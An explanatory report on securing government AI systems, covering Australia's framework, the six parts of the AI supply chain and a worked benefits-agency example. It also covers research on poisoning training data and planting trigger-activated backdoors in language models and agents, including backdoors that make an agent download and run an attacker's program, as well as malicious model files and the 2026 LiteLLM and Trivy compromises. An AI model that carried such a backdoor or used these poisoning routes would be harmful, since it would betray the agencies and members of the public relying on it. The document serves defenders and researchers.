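# Securing government AI systems: supply chain, staff access and national cybersecurity strategy

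## What must a government secure when it uses AI?

Government bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, search records, translate documents and pick out applications that need a closer look. Few build their own systems from scratch. An agency (here, any government body that uses an AI system, from a ministry to a local office) typically buys a model from one company, runs it on another company's computers, and connects it to restricted records. To keep the system secure, the agency has to protect the parts it made, bought and rents, and decide who may access each of them.

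On 21 June 2024, federal, state and territory ministers agreed to the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), a set of practices under eight ethical principles. Practice 4.3, "Secure systems and data", contains three duties. Each use of AI should comply with security and data protection laws, policies and guidelines, "including through an AI system's supply chains". Security measures should be consistent with the cyber security strategies and policies of every jurisdiction affected, which may mean the Commonwealth, a state, a territory or several at once. Governments should give only authorised staff access to their systems, applications and data stores, and only as far as their duties require.

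A national cybersecurity strategy is a government's published plan for protecting its country's networks, systems and data. Australia's strategy is listed first among the five documents that the ministers attached to practice 4.3. The other four are a certification framework for hosting government data, two guides to using AI securely, and a guide to insider threats, meaning harm done by people who already have access. Only two of the five documents are specific to AI, so the practice largely extends existing security rules to a new kind of system.

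The framework uses weaker wording for security than for some other duties. Governments "will" ensure that their use of AI complies with human rights, anti-discrimination and privacy law, but they "should" ensure that it complies with security rules. Neither verb creates a legal obligation by itself. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024), which advises the federal government on technology, described the framework as a set of recommendations with which each government would align its own assurance process. New South Wales was still doing so in February 2026, according to GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026). Binding rules come from elsewhere. Federal departments, for instance, are subject to the Protective Security Policy Framework, which requires them to implement the government's Information Security Manual (Digital Transformation Agency, *6. Privacy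 protection and security*).

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually divide what they protect into three properties. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, defines each in its manual's glossary, *Cyber security terminology* (2026). Confidentiality is the assurance that data reaches only authorised entities. Integrity is the assurance that only authorised entities have created, changed or deleted it. Availability is the assurance that authorised entities can access and use a system when they need to. A tax office loses confidentiality when a stranger reads a tax return, integrity when a stranger alters one, and availability when its own staff cannot open any.

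All three definitions depend on the word "authorised", but authorisation is a weaker test of security with AI than it used to be. A developer may train a model on millions of web pages, each written by someone authorised to edit it. If one of those people plants misleading text, nobody has changed data without authority, yet the model may still be faulty. Tampering with training data to make the resulting model misbehave is called data poisoning, and an agency can miss it by checking only who had permission to edit what.

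The glossary also widens the task by defining "system" and "user" broadly. A system includes its supply chain as well as its infrastructure and applications, so an agency's description of its system is incomplete without its suppliers. A user may be a person or a program. The Australian Signals Directorate counts AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text, among these programs.

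An authorised user's access depends on classification, the official marking that shows how sensitive information is and who may handle it. Australian markings run from OFFICIAL: Sensitive through PROTECTED and SECRET to TOP SECRET, in increasing order of the damage a compromise would do. Within those limits, security staff apply least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. For example, a cleared analyst in the defence ministry should not have access to personnel files that their work doesn't require.

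### The six components of the supply chain

Practice 4.3 does not explain the term "supply chains". The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) later did so in guidance that it first published on 16 October 2025 and reissued with seven foreign partners in March 2026. The AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system or that the system depends on, and the guidance divides it into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

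Data means the examples from which a model learns, together with the collections of documents that a system consults later; a tax office's archive of past rulings could serve as either. The model is the trained structure that turns an input into an output, such as a language model that an agency downloads from a public website. Around it sits software, for example the code library that loads the model's file into memory. Infrastructure is the servers, storage and networks on which all of this runs, say a data centre's internal network. Hardware is the equipment itself, above all the graphics processors, or GPUs, that carry out a model's calculations. Third-party services are whatever other firms do for the agency, from storing its data in a cloud to developing and managing the entire system. (Infrastructure and hardware share a heading in the guidance, which is why New Zealand's cyber security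 centre, in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists five items.)

An agency cannot protect parts of an AI system that it does not know it has, so provenance and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) both matter. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and who has changed it. An AIBOM is a structured list of the data, models, software and other parts that make up an AI system.

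The partners behind the March 2026 edition are the cyber security authorities of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Kingdom, along with South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the US National Security Agency. The text has the backing of eight governments' agencies, but it is guidance, not law. The summary of changes, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), includes a disclaimer that the material is general and no substitute for legal advice, and the guidance lets organisations choose measures based on their own risk assessments. It is meant for companies as well as governments. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* recommends it as a basis for the questions and requirements that buyers put to vendors. Contracts are probably its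 most direct route to legal force, because a supplier is bound by the requirements an agency writes into them.

The March revision kept the structure of the original and asked more of readers. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), which Australia issued alone, AIBOMs appear only as an emerging aid. The 2026 text tells organisations to require and maintain one, or equivalent documentation. Oddly, the older sentence calling AIBOMs "emerging" is still there further down, so an agency must now ask its suppliers for a document that the same guidance treats as unfinished. Other additions are

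- isolating and testing outside data before it enters internal systems;
- testing a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards;
- keeping a register of approved model versions;
- having an incident response plan for the AI supply chain.

The October 2025 edition cited a survey in which around 65% of organisations had felt the effects of an AI-related data leak, and research in which around 25% had suffered data poisoning. In the March edition, the eight agencies replaced these figures with "the majority" and "several organisations". The summary of changes gives no reason, but anyone who quotes the 2025 percentages should know that the later edition omits them.

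### How AI differs from ordinary software

Much of the guidance also applies to conventional IT systems. New software still needs to be checked, and the Australian Signals Directorate judges that most risks to AI hardware are similar to those for conventional equipment. The risks specific to AI are mostly in the models and the data, which take up most of the document.

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, and with patience another programmer can read the source code and work out what it will do. Nobody writes a model's behaviour this way. *Convoluted layers* (2025), a one-page primer from the Australian Signals Directorate, explains that a neural network, the usual design, consists of layers of nodes with weighted connections between them. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs improve. The result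 is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which determine how the model behaves. The file contains no written rules such as "be polite to claimants" or "never disclose an address". An engineer who holds it can copy it, run it and measure it, but will find it much harder to tell from the numbers what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, an agency can keep its data in-house and test the model as much as it likes, but the weights are nothing like readable source code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found model behaviour "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) concluded in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements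 for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that advancing systems would probably continue to behave in ways "difficult to predict, monitor and control". The Australian Signals Directorate recommends methods for showing which features of an input most influenced an output, but calls the field "still evolving".

A buyer therefore has to test a model rather than inspect it, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, perhaps an unusual phrase, so a tester who never enters that phrase sees a normal model.

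Storing so much data together creates a different risk. Organisations often gather training data in a single store because training runs more efficiently that way, and AI systems commonly retain further data to give the model context. An older office might have kept medical evidence, bank details and home addresses in separately secured systems. Copying them into one store means that a single break-in exposes them all. It also lets anyone who can read the store infer things that no single record contains. For example, someone with both a list of appointment times and a list of clinic addresses can guess at a diagnosis, although each list is fairly harmless alone. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations to consider what else someone could derive from their data, as well as what the data is worth.

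A model can also leak its training data. An attacker who queries or analyses the model may recover passages of that data, learn its general characteristics, or establish whether a particular record was in it. If the model was trained on fraud investigations, for example, even the presence of a person's file is secret. Deleting the original records does not solve the problem, because the model's weights may still contain the information.

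An AI system can also repeat what it reads in everyday use. Many systems use retrieval, which means that they look up documents and add them to the text the model reads. Anything in that text may appear in the model's answer, even if the person asking does not have permission to see the document it came from. Data can also leak without an attacker. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate warns of bugs that show one user's data to another. A document may also contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Unlike a conventional database, which treats the sentences in a letter only as content, a language model receives both instructions and documents as text and does not reliably tell them apart.

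### An example: the benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency introduces an AI assistant to help its caseworkers write thousands of letters a week. A caseworker opens a claim and requests a letter. A retrieval program fetches the claimant's file and the relevant rules, and a model uses them to produce a draft, which the caseworker corrects and sends. The agency bought the model from a developer, who trained it further on a few thousand of the agency's old letters. A contractor runs the system in its cloud.

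| Component | In the benefits agency | People with access |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Case files, benefit rules, old letters; the developer's original training data | Caseworkers, the agency's records managers, the contractor's storage administrators; for the original training data, the developer's staff and its data suppliers |
| Model | The bought language model, adjusted on old letters | The developer's engineers, the agency's project team, the contractor's staff who install new versions |
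| Software | The caseworker's screen, the retrieval program, free code libraries | The agency's programmers, the contractor's maintenance team, outside volunteers who maintain the libraries |
| Infrastructure | Servers, storage, networks and activity logs in the cloud | The contractor's system administrators, the agency's security team |
| Hardware | Graphics processors and other equipment in the data centre | Data-centre technicians, manufacturers who issue updates to the chips' built-in software |
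| Third-party services | Cloud hosting and an overnight support desk | The contractor's support staff and its subcontractors |

Caseworkers fill only one row of the table. Most of the people in the other rows don't work for the agency, and some, such as the volunteers, have no contract with it. Several also have more power over the system than any caseworker. An administrator at the contractor has what the Australian Signals Directorate calls a privileged account, which can change a system's settings, other people's permissions or the logs that record who did what. If the agency read "authorised staff" in practice 4.3 to mean only its own employees, it would control the least powerful accounts and overlook the rest. The agency needs to agree in writing with the contractor which of them is responsible for each safeguard.

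The agency does not fully control availability either. The letters stop if the data centre fails, and they may stop if the government decides that the model's developer is a danger. In the United States, the government can do this through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets it keep a supplier or product out of its systems.

The table leaves out one user, the retrieval program, because it is not a person. The program needs its own account to open case files, and the simplest setup lets that account open all of them. If the program does not check whose request it is serving, a caseworker with permission to see forty claims can ask the assistant about a neighbour's claim that is not among them and get an answer, bypassing the agency's limits on staff access.

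## How can an AI system be compromised before it arrives?

The benefits agency could set every permission correctly and still install an assistant that somebody had tampered with months earlier. An attacker can alter the data a model learns from, the model's weights, the file that stores them, the code libraries around the model, or the drivers and firmware of the chips it runs on. Criminals have used malicious model downloads and compromised libraries to steal passwords and access keys. The detailed evidence on poisoned data and backdoored models comes from laboratories, where researchers have made both attacks work on fairly small models.

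### Poisoned data

Data poisoning lets an attacker change a model without entering the developer's network. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set, such as the benefits agency's old letters.

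The Australian Signals Directorate describes two kinds of damage from poisoned data. The data may make a model less accurate or more biased in general, which an agency has some chance of noticing in routine tests. It may instead teach the model an unwanted response to one feature of the input. For example, a benefits model might handle almost every claim properly but mishandle those that mention a certain employer. Both kinds of harm appear once the model is in use, perhaps a year after the attacker altered the data.

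Antivirus software does little to detect a poisoned dataset, because it looks for malicious programs and the poison is ordinary text. The dataset is also too large for anyone to read. Checking that the data matches what its publisher released doesn't help if the attacker tampered with it before publication.

Poisoning can also be cheap. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address may change after the list is compiled and before a developer downloads it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an estimate that exploiting this gap could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. The survey also cites an experiment on retrieval, in which a system consults a collection of documents to answer questions. Planting five documents per question in that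 collection was enough to control the system's answer more than 90% of the time, without any influence on its training.

It is unclear how often this happens outside laboratories. The Australian Signals Directorate says hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but it names no victim, dataset or model.

### The 250-document experiment

Until late 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1%, to poison a model. This implied that the attack would become less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI; the AI company Anthropic; and the Alan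 Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a token being a word or part of a word. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean data, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

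The poisoned documents paired the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, with gibberish. According to Anthropic, the aim was to make a model write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce nonsense. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

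The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, and 250 were enough for it to succeed at all four model sizes. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, while the models still produced coherent text for ordinary prompts.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack still worked when the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. This is strong evidence that, at least for this behaviour, success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

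Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Llama. This result may matter more to the benefits agency than the first, because its developer fine-tuned the model on a few thousand letters. If someone had slipped poisoned letters into the archive, adding more genuine ones would probably not have weakened their effect. The researchers also point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though there has been less study of how feasible this is.

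The models also mostly behaved normally when the team tried phrases that resembled the fine-tuning trigger, so a tester would have to guess the phrase almost exactly to activate the backdoor.

The finding is limited because gibberish is a very simple behaviour. A letter-writing assistant that produced it would be a nuisance, but caseworkers would notice at once. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The pretraining tests also stopped before post-training, so they could not show whether a backdoor would reach the finished product. In a separate test, a backdoor switched the model's language from English to German, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

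### Getting the poison in and keeping it there

Anthropic argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers, whose main difficulty had always been getting chosen documents into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who can only post comments on other people's websites. They took pages from a public web archive and replaced comments with their own text, without posting anything on the live web. They then ran the pages through the kind of filters that developers use.

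Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in web comments would end up in a training dataset. Of the 181,857 pages they examined, 3.4% had a comment section. The text they inserted survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving text passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try around 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate covers one archive and one set of filters, and stricter filters would presumably let less through. They also examined online advertisements, which failed as a route because web crawlers don't save their text.

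The effect of poisoned data must still survive the developer's later training, and the 2026 studies disagree on whether it does. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. The models picked up the bias, but ordinary post-training removed most of it, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made it comply with them more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present, but a later round of clean training switched the backdoor off.

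In the most worrying result, larger models kept more of a backdoor, whereas Graf and colleagues' larger models had kept less of the bias. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through a full, clean post-training process that turned it into an AI agent able to run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was a folder name that could plausibly occur in a user's request, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

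The two teams implanted different things, which may explain the disagreement. A general preference for one company affects answers that later training also shapes, so that training can correct it. A rule tied to one trigger is less likely to be corrected, because the trigger almost never appears in clean post-training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it across both set-ups.

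The headline figure is high partly because of how Hu and colleagues counted successes. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and recorded a success if it ran the command in any of them, because an attacker needs only one. They also used far more poison than the 2025 team, with about half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data, in their main runs. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare trigger that an attacker would have to plant, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% with the full amount. The 250-document finding therefore does not carry over to a backdoor that makes an agent run commands. Even so, 1.4% is a lot for an agent that handles thousands of requests a week, if the attacker can get the trigger into what it reads.

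The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so an agency that ran only a standard performance test before accepting such a model would have found nothing wrong.

### Tampered models and malicious files

An attacker with access to a finished model can change its weights directly, without poisoning its training data, and publish the altered copy under a trustworthy name. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this model poisoning. It can worsen the model's performance generally, cause errors on one category of case, or add a backdoor. As with poisoned data, the damage shows up in the model's answers. A malware scanner would miss it because only the numbers in the file have changed.

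A malicious model file attacks the computer that loads it. Developers share a model by packing it into a file, a step called serialisation, and some common file formats can hold program code as well as numbers. If an attacker adds code to the file, it runs when someone loads the model, before the model has answered any questions. The model itself may work normally, so the agency might never notice anything odd about its answers.

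Attacks of this kind have happened repeatedly. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that researchers had already found many malicious repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models. The paper studies model files in pickle, a format widely used with the programming language Python. Hugging Face scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden contents, but such lists are never complete. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that malicious files were still getting past the security checks of popular sharing sites in 2025.

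The lure can be simple, as a case from May 2026 shows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers copied the real model's description almost word for word but changed the instructions to tell users to run an extra script. On Windows machines, that script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and access keys for cloud services.

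The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated, as 657 of the accounts that liked it had names matching one of two automatic patterns. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate how many people the attackers robbed, but the case shows that popularity on such a site is poor evidence of safety. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

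Two features of the attack would have helped it past ordinary checks. The malicious script was separate from the weights, so an agency that insisted on a safe format for the weights and then followed the instructions would still have lost its passwords. The script also fetched its password-stealing program from another website, so the program was not in the files users first downloaded, and the attackers could change that website at any time.

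Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. A model has billions of weights, and an attacker can store fragments of a program in them by making small changes to many of them without affecting the model's answers. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, antivirus software may not typically check weights, and loading or running the model could allow the fragments to be reassembled and executed while the model performs as expected. The malware may also stay inactive until an attacker wants to use it. The guidance describes a known technique but gives no example of a victim, so it does not establish that attackers have used it.

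### Drivers, firmware and libraries

AI models run on chips that need their own drivers and firmware. A driver is the program through which an operating system uses a device, and firmware is software stored on the device itself. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate counts both as additional openings for an attacker. Tampered firmware could do harm whenever the machine is on. Security software running in the operating system may not detect it, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove it. The guidance cites no attack of this kind on AI chips. The benefits agency's contractor installs driver and firmware updates, and the agency would have no reason to know when.

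Attacks on code libraries have a much longer record. Some libraries contain accidental flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate reports critical vulnerabilities in several major AI libraries, some of which could let an attacker take full control of a machine remotely. In other cases, an attacker gets malicious code into an official release. In 2024, users who installed a compromised version of one AI library also installed a program that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. Malicious code of this kind does harm from installation or first use. Ordinary checks may miss it because the update has the right name and comes through the normal channel from a supplier the organisation trusts.

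Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. This free library lets a program send requests to many companies' models through a single interface, so it often runs where the keys to all of them are stored. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* put its downloads at more than 95 million a month. On 24 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install libraries. They remained available for about 40 minutes. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued a warning the next day. The OECD's incident record, *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), classed the theft of credentials as direct harm.

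The attackers had started further upstream, with Trivy, a free scanner that developers use to look for security flaws in their software. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by a security company, traces the sequence. In late February, an automated agent stole an access token from Trivy's developers, Aqua Security. The company replaced its credentials but did not manage to cancel all the old access at once. On 19 March, TeamPCP used what remained to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's own build process installed the scanner automatically, which exposed the credentials that the attackers needed next. (Accounts differ on exactly how the two malicious versions then reached PyPI.)

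An organisation could receive the malicious version of LiteLLM without choosing it, because several popular tools for building AI agents install it as a component. Engineers found the malware because it had a bug that crashed their machines. Better-written malware might have lasted much longer than 40 minutes.

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) repeats an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK, which warned that the figures were reconstructed and needed independent verification. SOCRadar went through 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 organisations, or 95%, already appeared in them before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Only about 100 organisations first appeared on or after the day of the LiteLLM release, so most of the exposure must have come from Trivy. The records include eight .gov domains, which US public bodies use. Those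 bodies were potentially exposed, but the records don't establish that anyone used a credential stolen from them.

The second attack came in October. LiteLLM's own report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces it to a master key that the company had accidentally made public in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) recounts that staff noticed the mistake at the time and deleted the exposed file but left the key valid. Five months later, an attacker used the key to get into LiteLLM's code repositories and publish another malicious version, which stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

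In both chains, a supplier had noticed a leaked credential but failed to disable it completely. An agency further down the chain could hardly have discovered that by examining the software it received.

### The European Commission breach

The best-documented government victim of the March campaign is the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers got in through the compromised version of Trivy. It gave three reasons: the Commission had received that version through its normal software updates, the break-in began on the day of the Trivy attack (19 March), and the attackers targeted the kind of cloud credentials the malware was built to steal.

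The attackers used a stolen key to get into one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, then created another key for an existing user to avoid notice. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which another criminal group published on 28 March. The data related to websites run for 42 Commission departments and other internal clients, and for at least 29 other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and some messages from members of the public.

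On 24 March, five days after the break-in, the Commission's security staff received their first alerts about unusual traffic and possible misuse of the account. An intruder with a valid key looks much like an authorised user until they do something out of the ordinary. The Commission secured the key the next day. No website went offline, CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into other accounts, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

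The Commission's case shows that a government can lose data through a tool that its technical staff use to build and check software. The benefits agency's contractor may well run a scanner like Trivy each time it prepares a new version of the assistant, and a list of the assistant's own components would probably leave that scanner out. The Commission breach was not an attack on an AI system, since Trivy is a general security tool and the account supported public websites. CERT-EU also does not connect the breach to LiteLLM, which the attackers reached five days later from the same starting point. For an AI library, a closer comparison is the AI company Mercor, which *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists as the first victim of the wider campaign to identify itself publicly.

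## How can an agency check what it was supplied?

Suppose the benefits agency's developer delivers a new version of the letter-writing model. Before caseworkers use it, the agency and its contractor can run a series of checks, from choosing where to open the file to recording which version they approved. Each check is narrow, and a model can pass nearly all of them and still contain a backdoor, so the agency needs to know exactly what a pass means.

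### Quarantine and safe file formats

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to hold outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and to scan it for malicious content and poisoning before moving it elsewhere. The same precaution makes sense for a model. The contractor would open the delivery on a machine with no connection to the case files or the internet. Any program in the delivery that tried to contact an outside server would fail, and the machine's logs could record the attempt. This isolation would have protected people who tried the fake Privacy Filter model in May 2026, because its script had to fetch the password-stealing program from another website.

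If nothing happens in quarantine, the agency knows only that the delivery did no visible harm on that machine during that time. Some malware stays inactive until a set date or an instruction, and a backdoor in the weights doesn't need to do anything to the machine.

The contractor should also insist on a safe file format such as Safetensors, which can hold a model's weights but no executable program. If only an older format is available, some loading software can be set to read the weights and ignore everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both measures and says they rarely have significant downsides.

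A file in a safe format should not run an attacker's code when the contractor opens it, unless the loading software has a flaw. The format does not change the model's behaviour, so a backdoored model keeps its backdoor after conversion to a safe format. The contractor also has to check any scripts that came with the weights, which is where the attack in the fake Privacy Filter was hidden.

### Hashes and digital signatures

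The contractor can next use a hash to check whether the file is the one the developer meant to send. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the result is 64 characters long, however large the file is. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The developer calculates the hash before delivery, the contractor calculates it again on arrival, and the two compare results.

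A match shows that the contractor has the same file the developer hashed, but not that the file was sound to begin with. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that the check verifies integrity against the source and misses any change made before publication. If someone had slipped poisoned letters into the benefits agency's archive, the developer would have trained the model on them and hashed the poisoned result, so the contractor's hash would still match.

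The agency also has to consider where the expected hash came from. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature reduces this risk. The developer signs the file with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key could have produced it.

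A valid signature shows that somebody with the developer's key approved this exact file. That is normally the developer, but keys are sometimes stolen. The LiteLLM attackers published their malicious versions through the library's normal channel, so a hash taken from that channel would have matched the malicious file. A signature would have helped only if the attackers had been unable to get the signing key.

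For hardware, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations accept only signed drivers and firmware and turn on verified boot, which makes a machine check the signatures on its own start-up software. The benefits agency can't do either on a contractor's machines, but it can ask for the configuration records.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is supposed to cover a file's whole history, whereas a hash covers only one moment. For the archive of old letters, the agency could record which system exported them, which accounts had added or edited any, and the hash of the whole collection when the agency handed it over. If the developer's copy had a different hash, someone must have changed it after the handover. If the record showed that an unfamiliar account had added 250 letters the week before the export, the agency would have reason to investigate.

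Few suppliers can offer anything as thorough for the much larger collections used in pretraining. The Australian Signals Directorate says that methods for tracking every change to a dataset since its creation are still being developed. Researchers have built tools that do part of this for training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several, including AIBoMGen, which produces a signed record while a model is training, and AICert, which ties the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting model to a proof generated by the hardware.

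Such a proof can establish that a particular model came from particular data, but not that the data was clean. A web page with a poisoned comment can still have an accurate provenance record, because the text did come from that address on that date. Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers bad data, because the agency can then find out which models were trained on it.

### What goes into an AIBOM

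The AIBOM collects these details in one list that software can read. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) sets out the minimum contents that governments have agreed on, sorted into seven groups called clusters. The working group published it in May 2026 on behalf of the cyber security agencies of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, working with the European Commission. The invented entries below show how the benefits agency's AIBOM might look.

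| Cluster | Entries for the letter-writing assistant |
|---|---|
| Metadata (about the list itself) | Author: the developer. Version 1.0, 2 November 2026. Developer's digital signature. |
| System | Letter Assistant 3.2: a language model, a retrieval program, a caseworker's screen and 140 code libraries, with version numbers. Case files pass from the agency's records to the contractor's cloud. Purpose: drafting benefits letters. |
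| Models | Letter Model 3.2, fine-tuned from a named general-purpose model. SHA-256 hash of the weights. Known weakness: sometimes cites repealed rules. |
| Datasets | 4,000 agency letters from 2021 to 2025, with a hash. Pretraining data: unknown, developer declined to disclose. |
| Infrastructure | Contractor's cloud in a named region; type of graphics processor; driver version. |
| Security | Access controls on the weights; date and result of the last malware scan. |
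| Performance | 388 of 400 test letters needed no factual correction. |

The list is voluntary, and the working group says it creates no requirements. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts it with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. The list also supplements the general list for software, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, including Australia, updated two months later in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). An agency that asked only for the AI list could miss details it needs about ordinary code.

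An AIBOM is a set of claims by its author. The G7 list has separate entries for the author and the system's producer, because a customer or an outside firm may write the document. A signature shows who made the claims and that nobody has altered them since. The agency can test some of the claims, for instance by recalculating the hash of the weights and comparing the library versions with those on the contractor's machines. It has no comparable way to test a statement about what the original developer used for pretraining.

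An AIBOM is most valuable when someone discovers a flaw in a component. On the day of the March attack, an agency with a complete AIBOM could have searched it to find where its systems used LiteLLM, including where another tool had installed the library. An agency without one would have had to ask every supplier and wait for replies.

### How complete and reliable AIBOMs are

Erfan and colleagues measured how much of an AIBOM anyone can fill in from public information. They ran a free AIBOM generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each AIBOM out of 100 according to which fields are filled in. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

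Almost all the AIBOMs included the basic identifying fields. About 73% gave a licence, 39% named a dataset, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% contained a safety risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text. An agency that checked only whether the description field was filled in would have accepted almost every AIBOM.

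These figures probably make publishers look worse than they are. Seven fields about the model, including its intended use, were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs. Publishers often describe intended use in the documentation on a model's page, so the generator probably doesn't pick it up, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may have influenced which fields appeared. The scores also measure only whether a field is filled, so false entries would count too. The study is good evidence that an agency can't expect a downloaded open-weight model to come with an adequate AIBOM, but weaker evidence about what a paid supplier could provide if a contract required it.

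Checking an AIBOM's format is much easier than checking its truth. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates AIBOMs automatically while an AI program runs, and a checker for them. In a test on 25 files, some real and some synthetic, the checker caught every formatting error, such as a missing hash or an invalid date. The sample was small, and the checker would pass a false statement in the correct format.

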